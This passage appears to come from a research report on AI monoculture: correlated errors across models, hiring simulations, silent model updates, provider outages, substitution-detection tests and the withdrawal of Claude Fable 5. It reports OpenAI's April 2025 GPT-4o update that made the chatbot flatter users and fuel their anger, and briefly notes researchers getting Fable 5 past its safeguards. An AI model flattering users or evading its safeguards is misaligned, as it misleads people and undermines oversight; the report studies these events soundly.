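If both firms use the vendor's list, they hire the top two people on it, so they miss her only when she comes third, which happens 20% of the time. One of them hires her the other 80% of the time. If both firms interview, the first to hire gets her half the time. In the other half, the second firm makes its own ranking of the two remaining candidates and picks her 62.5% of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires her 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or 81.25%, of the time.

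| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that one of them does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both use the vendor's list | 40% | 80% |
| One uses the list, the other interviews | 47.5% with the list, 37.5% with interviews | 85% |
| Both interview | 40.6% | 81.25% |

A firm does better with the list whatever its rival does. If the rival uses the list, the firm gets 40% with the list and 37.5% by interviewing. If the rival interviews, those figures are 47.5% and 40.6%. So both firms use the list, and each ends up slightly worse off than if both had interviewed.

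Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the interviews are, there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though their combined result would be better if both interviewed. The proof requires the rankings to meet two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second on the same list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. The result does not apply to every more accurate algorithm. In the example, a vendor that put the outstanding candidate first more than 62.5% of the time would leave the firms better off than if both interviewed.

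*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the loss. For any number of firms and rankings, the people hired in an equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its choice alone, are worth in total at least half as much as those hired in the best possible arrangement. In the example, the ratio is 80 to 85.

The proof has two cases. In the first, at least half the value of the best arrangement comes from candidates whom rivals would hire first in the equilibrium. Those candidates are also hired in the equilibrium, so it has at least half the best arrangement's value. In the second, more than half the value comes from candidates who would still be available to the firms that want them. If we add up the results each firm could expect from switching alone to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement, the total is at least half the best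 arrangement's value. Since no firm gains by switching, the equilibrium must be worth at least that much.

The guarantee depends on the rankings being noisy but not biased, meaning that, given the rest of the list, any two candidates are at least as likely to appear in the right order as in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit if rankings can violate this condition without restriction. Faults inherited from a shared model, which matter most here, could well violate it. An example is a tendency to mark down good applicants with an unusual career path. The guarantee also counts only the value to firms, so it does not address what happens to a good candidate whom every firm rejects.

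### Counting the people whom every system fails

*Picking on the Same Person* provides a measure for that candidate's problem. If k systems have failure rates p₁ to pₖ, the homogenization ratio is

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

The denominator is the share expected if the systems failed independently, so H = 1 means the systems fail together no more often than they would by chance. H is about 1,000 in the earlier example of three systems with a common cause.

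The highest possible value of the ratio H depends on the systems' failure rates. If two systems each fail half the people, H cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if they fail exactly the same people. If each fails 1% of people, H can reach 100, and a value of 2 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.01.

The researchers first tested the effect of shared training data. Using US census records, they trained separate models to predict whether a person has a job, how their income compares with the poverty line, and whether they have health insurance. The three models learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same population. The researchers ran similar tests on German credit records and a third dataset. Sharing records generally raised H but hardly changed the models' individual error rates. The pattern was reliable overall, but in some runs the separate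 samples produced as many joint failures or more.

In the census data, H stayed near 1 for racial groups but was higher for individuals, so an audit that compared only the groups' average treatment would have missed most of the effect.

A mathematical result in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains one way that shared training data can make models fail on the same cases. It concerns a small group of qualified people who may be missing from the data. If the group makes up one person in 1,000 and the shared dataset covers 1,000 people drawn at random, there is a 37% chance that the dataset includes nobody from the group. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. If the group is missing, every model trained on the dataset may reject the same qualified person, because nothing in the data separates the group from people who should be rejected.

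Training another model on the same data doesn't correct errors caused by what the data leaves out. Cohen and colleagues found that it can help when the error comes from chance events during training, such as the random starting weights, because another run may get the case right. Two vendors that buy the same dataset can therefore correct some of each other's chance errors.

Sharing a foundation model gave less consistent results. *Picking on the Same Person* reports tests of separate detectors for earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The researchers built the detectors in three ways: by training from scratch, by fine-tuning the image model CLIP, and by linear probing, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its outputs. They expected more joint failures where the detectors shared more weights, but the detectors trained from scratch had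 the highest H. Between the two methods that used CLIP, probing had a higher H than fine-tuning, as expected.

The researchers suggest that the detectors trained from scratch had learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training made the detectors built on it less likely to do so. This explanation seems plausible, but they did not test it. If it is right, the study in effect compared two kinds of shared data.

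They also adapted RoBERTa, a language model, to four tasks, including sorting news articles and detecting hate speech. Probing again produced the most homogenization (the highest H). A method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged produced about as much homogenization as full fine-tuning, which can change all of them. The number of unchanged weights therefore doesn't reliably predict how similarly two products will fail. The text tasks had no people in common, so the researchers could compare only how the systems treated men and women as groups.

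### Models fine-tuned from one base

Insurers have an interest in whether products built on the same base model fail together. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, studied this question at the reinsurer Munich Re and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. They fine-tuned eight language models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on four text tasks, and adapted eight image models to four image tasks. For each pair of tasks, they checked whether the base models that produced low average error rates on one task also produced low rates on the other.

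Products that shared a model often failed on the same cases. Two related image models, VGG16 and VGG19, made fewer errors than two ResNet models on every image dataset. On text tasks, error rates rose and fell together for judging the sentiment of financial news, the sentiment of financial tweets and the emotion in ordinary tweets. The error rate for sorting news by topic followed the others less closely.

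In this experiment, Li and colleagues showed that a base model that is good or bad for one task tends to be so for several. The tasks used different texts or images, so there was no case that two products could both get wrong. The experiment is therefore not evidence that products with a common base fail simultaneously, though it is sometimes taken as such. The result still matters to anyone exposed to many deployers of one model, because p rises for all of them at once if the base is worse than expected. Each correlation is based on only eight base models, which is too few for a precise estimate.

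In another test, they did compare errors case by case, after fine-tuning the different language models on the same financial news. The errors were correlated across much of the group, more widely than among the image classifiers in a similar test. But the language models shared fine-tuning data and not a base model, so the result is better evidence about shared data than about a shared foundation model.

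### The same wrong answer from different developers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models to see whether a buyer can avoid shared failures by choosing models from different companies. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards: Stanford University's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one on Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

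When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

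The 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often two models fail together. It matters most when a firm uses one model to check another, because a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by having some models grade the rest. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. The overrating was especially strong for models from the grader's own developer.

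They then looked for features that predict agreement. On Hugging Face, after allowing for other differences, pairs from the same developer agreed on 6.6 percentage points more of their joint errors, and pairs with the same base architecture on 7.6 points more. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. By their estimates, two models there that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13.5 points more of their joint errors than two average models. A buyer who picked the best model from each of two developers might therefore get less variety in errors than expected.

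On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A shared origin would explain this agreement, but Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models. If they are linked, a firm that bought both for variety would have gained almost no variety by doing so.

### A simulated job market

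Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated scores would affect applicants. Twenty language models from five companies rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In the simplest simulation, all the firms advertise the same job and each interviews its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If every firm uses the same model, the same 75% of applicants get no interview. If 20 firms choose at random and independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) get no interview. When the 20 firms used a varied set of models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview.

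The models often agreed, but not necessarily on mistakes. Twenty perfect recruiters, each choosing the best quarter of applicants, would also reject the same 75%. The 20% figure therefore mixes justified rejections with shared errors.

A second simulation comes closer to separating them. Each firm could hire only one person, each applicant could take only one job, and the researchers had rated a sample of the applications by hand. Among the markets that used language models, the best applicants were least likely to find a job when every firm used the same model, which fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory. But firms did best when each used one of the latest models. The errors of those models were more alike than those of models picked at random, so in this test the firms gained more from better accuracy than from variety.

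Applicants who found work had more choice when all firms used the same model, because the few favoured applicants received several offers and could take the job they liked most. But making more applications helped less. Making 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job in that market, whereas it raised the chance about sevenfold when firms ranked people at random.

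The five newest models in the test date from 2024, and all 20 scored the CVs without the instructions, data and human reviewers that a vendor would add. Those additions could make real screening tools differ from one another more than the models did, or less if many vendors write similar instructions.

### Forecasts and the people who read them

Errors that models share could spread further if people adopt them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, but removing 154 suspicious questions barely changed the figure, to 0.78.

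From this, Spiro estimates that three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. The usual formula, 3/(1 + 2r), gives about 1.2. It comes from applying the earlier variance calculation to an average of three forecasts.

Both estimates probably make the models look more alike than they are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if half the events happened and two people picked unrelated numbers at random between 0 and 1, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. So 0.77 is much weaker evidence of a shared bias than it looks. Spiro contrasts it with figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from other research, but that comparison is fair only if those researchers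 calculated errors the same way.

All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Because their errors run in the same direction, averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias.

Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts tended to move toward the models' forecasts. They also moved toward the true outcomes, as expected when more information arrives. After Spiro adjusted for that, the models' remaining influence was small and not statistically significant. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were far more accurate than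 those of any of the three models, so people with less practice might rely on the models more.

Another comparison suggests that people may have influenced the models, rather than the reverse. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters and the models tended to overestimate in the same subject areas, such as technology, perhaps because the models had learned from what people wrote. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only five subject areas.

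### How much agreement to expect

All these comparisons need a baseline, an assumption about how often independent systems would agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Their criticism comes from within the field, since Garg also worked on the leaderboard study and Raghavan on the 2021 hiring model.

Differences in question difficulty can make two unrelated models fail together more often than a simple baseline predicts. Suppose each model fails 5% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model fails 30% of the test, so the baseline predicts that both will fail on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the questions. Even if the models fail independently on each question, the actual figure is the average of 0.05² and 0.55², or about 15%. The homogenization ratio, which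 is the actual figure divided by the baseline, would be 1.7.

To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates the probability that model j gets item i right as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method can also allow for a wrong answer that tempts nearly everyone. They subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and measured the correlation in what was left.

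Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Some correlations on HELM went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Those on Hugging Face also shrank, but some clearly remained.

The low figures on Helm might still be misleading, because the method has to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the method classifies the affected questions as hard and treats the shared failures as expected. Jo and colleagues showed this by first analysing OpenAI's models alone, whose errors seemed almost unrelated, and then adding models from other companies, which made correlations appear. The same thing happened with 40 closely related classifiers trained to predict people's incomes.

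Adding more detail to the baseline doesn't solve the problem either, because a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, as Jo and colleagues proved. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of agreement count as normal, then check whether other reasonable choices give the same answer.

Jo and colleagues checked this by letting models differ in two kinds of ability instead of one. On HELM, the models still fell roughly along a single line from weak to strong. Their failures may be independent once ability is accounted for, or the group may be too uniform to reveal what the models share. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters, which matched their families and contributors better than their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that Hugging Face has some real monoculture.

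The critique does not change the raw counts. When two Helm models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. A joint failure does a deployer the same harm whether the models shared a fault or the question was hard.

The finding that models with the same developer or architecture agree more also holds up fairly well on Hugging Face, where all the pairs answered the same questions and the clusters show the same pattern. The claim that better models are becoming more alike is less secure. Accurate models fail mostly on hard questions, and a hard question may have one wrong answer that is much more tempting than the rest. Two strong models would then choose that answer even if they had nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this.

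If two products fail on the same cases because they inherited a fault from M, switching to a product with an unrelated base model may fix those failures. Switching will help much less if the cases are simply hard. A buyer can get some idea of the cause by running an unrelated model on the cases both products got wrong, along with a sample of ordinary cases for comparison.

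## Updates, outages and withdrawals that reach every product at once

A fault in a model's weights does harm only when a product receives an input that triggers it. But if the developer changes the model, loses a data centre or has to withdraw the model, products with nothing in common except their supplier can change or stop within hours, whatever inputs they receive.

### Pinned versions, aliases and retirement dates

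A product that calls a developer's service names a model in every request. Some names refer to a single version, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which includes the version's date. A deployer that uses such a name has pinned the version and expects the developer to keep serving the same model under it. Other names are aliases, which the developer can point at a newer version at any time. Every product that uses the alias then switches to the new weights, even though no deployer has changed its software.

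Pinning delays change but doesn't prevent it. Old versions tie up expensive hardware, so developers set retirement dates after which a pinned name stops working. All the products pinned to one version share that deadline, and each vendor has to test a successor before then. Until a vendor switches, its product misses any improvements in the newer version.

A pinned name fixes only the model's weights, θ in the notation f(x; θ). The developer can still change the software that computes f, or the instructions and filters around the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok ran with a modified system prompt on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

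### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes in the later stages of training, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can train a model to agree with users because they sometimes prefer replies that do. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

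OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the version because the other results were good. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same approval that had helped cause the fault.

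OpenAI started rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users could learn of the change only from the chatbot's behaviour. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

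OpenAI's account is about ChatGPT itself. A vendor whose product called a pinned, older version of GPT-4o should not have received the update, but one whose product used an alias might have, depending on which version OpenAI pointed the alias to.

### Faults in the software that runs the model

Between August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers although the company had not changed the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

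The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that would allow much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too.

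On 25 August, a faulty setting on Google's TPU chips began causing the model to assign high probabilities to text fragments that made no sense in context. Its answers to English questions occasionally contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault came from an attempted repair. To choose the next fragment of text, the software must find the most probable candidates. Since December 2024, Anthropic had used a workaround for a bug that sometimes lost the top one. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote that code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the top candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The errors depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had just run, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

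The cloud companies that resell Claude were much less affected. The two TPU faults did not reach them, and misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A deployer that had moved from Anthropic's own service to Amazon's would have kept the same θ and avoided most of the faults. But Amazon's customers got the repair last. Anthropic deployed it on 4 September and completed it on Amazon's service by the 18th.

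Users began complaining about Claude's output in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. On 12 September, Anthropic told customers on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

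In spring 2026, Claude Code users made similar complaints of declining quality for six weeks, but the cause was narrower. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the decline to three changes in the product. The model's weights and the API that other companies use were unaffected. A vendor running its own coding agent on the same Claude model would therefore have had no such decline, though it could hardly have known that from the complaints alone.

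### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

Deployers can test a service without waiting for complaints by statistically comparing its replies with a reference sample. They can produce the reference by running their own copy of the model if its weights are public, but for a closed model they have to use earlier replies from the same service.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the two samples by similarity. Let k(y, z) be the number of positions at which replies y and z have the same character. If y and y′ are two reference replies to a prompt, and z and z′ are two of the service's replies, the distance between the sources is

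D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E means the average over many pairs. If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources are as alike as replies from one source, so D is zero. Suppose that each reply is a single word, that the reference answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, and that the service answers "yes" only 70% of the time. Counting a matching word as 1, the averages are 0.82, 0.58 and 0.66, which gives D = 0.08.

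Small samples of replies differ by chance even when the model is the same. To allow for this, the tester can pool all the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate D. If very few random splits give a D as large as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ.

In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected quantized or watermarked models 77% of the time. It almost always detected when a completely different model had replaced the original. It could also use a model's continuations of Wikipedia articles to detect that the model had been fine-tuned on computer code, which fits the earlier finding that narrow training has wide effects.

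Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Rounding the weights or changing how the software picks each word fragment also alters the replies, so the result doesn't show that these providers were dishonest or that their models were worse. However, only two providers had disclosed such changes. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, and says that none of the providers saw the results before publication.

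Each of these tests cost less than a dollar, but hourly checks add up. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper test for services that report the probabilities behind each fragment as well as the fragment itself. They sent the letter "x", asked for one fragment in reply and compared the average log probabilities over time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, against $146 with Gao and colleagues' test. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though small LoRA changes were harder to detect.

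A study of 189 services from ten companies found 37 probable changes in more than four months of monitoring. Three were in services from OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which were observed for a combined total of about 11 years. The other 34 were in services from the remaining seven companies, which mainly host open-weight models. Those services were observed for about 31 years in total, so each changed roughly once per year. None of OpenAI's 19 services, including the pinned gpt-4o-2024-08-06, showed a change, so pinning seems to have worked there. Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware.

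Fewer than a quarter of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) work around this by searching for prompts where two possible first fragments of the response are tied as most probable. A slight change in the model breaks the tie, which the tester can detect from the text alone. They report that this costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

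A dishonest reseller might swap the model on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. If P is the distribution of replies from the advertised model, R is that of a cheaper one and ε is the share of requests that get the cheaper model, a customer receives

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

Gao and colleagues' D is a squared distance, so when only a fraction ε of requests is swapped, D is ε² times what a complete swap would produce. Swapping 10% of requests gives 1% of the full value. Accidental faults can be equally hard to spot. For example, Anthropic's misrouting affected 0.8% of requests for its first few weeks.

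Legitimate differences between hosts make partial swaps even harder to detect. Hosts choose different settings for randomness, penalise repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated two earlier tests to tolerate such differences. One was Gao and colleagues' test, and the other, as *DiFR* (2025) explains it, ranks each reply from the service among about 100 replies from a trusted copy and checks that the ranks are evenly spread. With 200 requests, neither recalibrated test ever detected a 10% swap.

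*API-TAIL* looks instead for individual replies that don't fit. A copy of the advertised model scores each reply by how much more surprising its fragments are than expected:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

Here sₜ is the surprise at fragment t (minus the log of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's predicted probabilities. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first chooses the temperature (randomness setting) that brings them closest to zero overall. It then raises an alarm if more replies have z above 3 than honest settings would produce. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. On 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time.

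The test did worst when the swapped-in model was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. Customers might most want to catch this kind of substitution, but the test never detected a 10% swap, even with 400 requests. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

*KBF* (2026) avoids that requirement by using the developer's official service as the reference. The method uses questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, where other models tend to answer differently. It caught all 155 substitutions in its test and flagged none of the 16 genuine services. A customer can use it to check a reseller, but it assumes that the developer is serving the right model.

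### Outages and shared data centres

An outage is much easier to notice than a change in behaviour, since requests fail or return errors, but its cause may be harder to establish. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had disruptions on the same morning. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives the times in Pacific time. Anthropic reported raised error rates on three models at 6.23 a.m., and all three companies had reported problems by 7.45. OpenAI marked its incident as resolved at 9.15, Anthropic did the same a minute later, and xAI reported a fix at 10.05.

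The cause is clear only for xAI's Grok. SpaceX said an outage at its Memphis data centre had affected Grok, and apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them. In May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first large data centre in Memphis. The same outage likely affected Anthropic too, but ITPro reports no confirmation from either company, and Anthropic also uses other companies' data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud failures that day, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

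OpenAI attributed its problem to a "routing error" that began at about 7.43 a.m. Some people on X suggested that users of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's problem started 80 minutes after Anthropic's, which fits that theory, but nobody has published evidence of a surge. If the theory is right, an outage at one developer raises the risk of an outage at another, so a firm that keeps a second supplier as a backup has less protection than it thinks.

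The episode also complicates the concentration figures in the first section, which count model providers. Two providers that rent space in the same data centre can fail together even if their models have nothing in common.

Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counts a major disruption day whenever user reports exceed ten times a service's normal daily number. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports six such days at leading AI services in the first three months of 2025 and 51 in the same months of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Microsoft Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two, so the rise reflects one developer more than the industry.

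User reports are an imperfect measure of outages. They count complaints, so a brief failure at a busy hour can produce more reports than a long one at night. A service that gets few complaints on a normal day reaches ten times that number more easily than one that gets many, and a fast-growing service may reach that threshold partly because it has more users than when the baseline was set. People also tend to report the product they can see. If a failure in M stops the retailer's chatbot, customers will probably blame the retailer, and the failure may never appear under the developer's name. The figures support the claim that Claude had many more bad days in early 2026, but they don't measure how long it was down or how many downstream products stopped.

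### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time. The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that everyone else lost access too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

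Willison, a software developer, wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered until just before 9.59 p.m., when the service returned an error message with an instruction to use an older model, Opus 4.8. Deployers had less than five hours between the order and the cut-off, and many probably learned of the cut-off from the same message. A product would have stopped working unless it treated the error as a signal to switch models, in which case it could have kept running on different weights.

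Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It advises companies to search their systems for aliases, routing rules and outside vendors that might still send requests to the two models. A company whose software automatically adopted the newest model might have switched to Fable 5 and lost access to it the same week. The note also warns that a replacement model might need its own review before a company relies on it.

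The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method had revealed nothing dangerous. In its own tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Anthropic also said that the government did not detail its concern in its letter.

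On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for their provider to restore it. Deployers now know that a model can become unavailable in an evening for reasons unrelated to anything they did. Their position is therefore not quite the same as before the order, although Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the restoration as a return to it.

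### Exclusion by a customer and by a supplier

A withdrawal can also apply to only some customers. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The meaning of that term depends on the statute. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion column in PJ Media, compares the two that the Pentagon used. The definition in 10 U.S.C. § 3252 centres on an adversary that might sabotage or maliciously subvert a system, while 41 U.S.C. § 4713 covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate how the technology works.

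Two courts considered the designations separately. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's action in March and ruled in August that the designation under § 3252 was unlawful. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation under § 4713 while it heard that case, then upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and PJ Media reports that she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

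After that ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. Because the exclusion extends to contractors, they have to find every product in their defence work that runs on Claude, including those whose vendors don't mention it.

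The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear changes to Claude that would stop it from doing permitted tasks. Every deployer that calls a developer's service is exposed to some extent to the developer's power to make such changes. By the majority's reasoning, the law could reach other developers that build usage limits into their models, even if nobody suspects them of sabotage.

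Suppliers can also cut off individual customers. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought the code editor Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intends to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. That gave Cursor about eleven weeks' warning, compared with a few hours for users of Fable 5. Cursor can still offer its own Composer models, a protection it gained by building on Kimi K2.5's open weights.

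### Central repair and irrevocable release

A developer that can disable a model everywhere can also repair it everywhere. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Deployers didn't have to install anything, because their requests pass through the classifier on the way to the model. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic expects people to find other ways around its safeguards.

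The side effects of a central repair also reach every product that uses the model. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A coding product built on Fable 5 can therefore get some answers from a different model.

Nobody has this control over an open-weight model. If the June order had concerned one, it could not have reached the copies already downloaded. After OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that the developer of an open model could not have done the same. But a faulty update to an open model would also have spread more slowly, because each holder decides whether to install it and can keep the old file.

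Hosting weakens this contrast because many users of open models never hold the weights. A large model such as Llama 3.1 405B needs more hardware than most of them have, so they send their requests to a hosting company, which can repair, replace or withdraw the model for all its customers. The 34 probable changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected suggest that hosts change something fairly often. These users can still move to another host that offers the original weights, which users of Fable 5 could not do in June.

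Derived models are the hardest to repair. If Moonshot corrected a serious fault in Kimi K2.5, Cursor would still have to train the fault out of Composer 2.5 or redo most of the work that went into that model. Smaller teams with fine-tuned copies might never hear of the fault, and Moonshot has no complete list of them.

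## Why the same model can be low-risk in a notebook and high-risk in an agent

Every product that runs on checkpoint M can produce the same wrong output. Whether that output causes damage depends on how the product uses it.

### One wrong command in two places

Suppose somebody asks M for a database command that deletes customer records more than seven years old. M leaves out the date condition, so the command would delete every record. M could make this mistake in either the analyst's notebook or the software company's coding agent.

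The analyst's notebook can't reach a database, so the command is only text there. It does nothing unless she overlooks the missing condition and copies the command into a program that can reach one.

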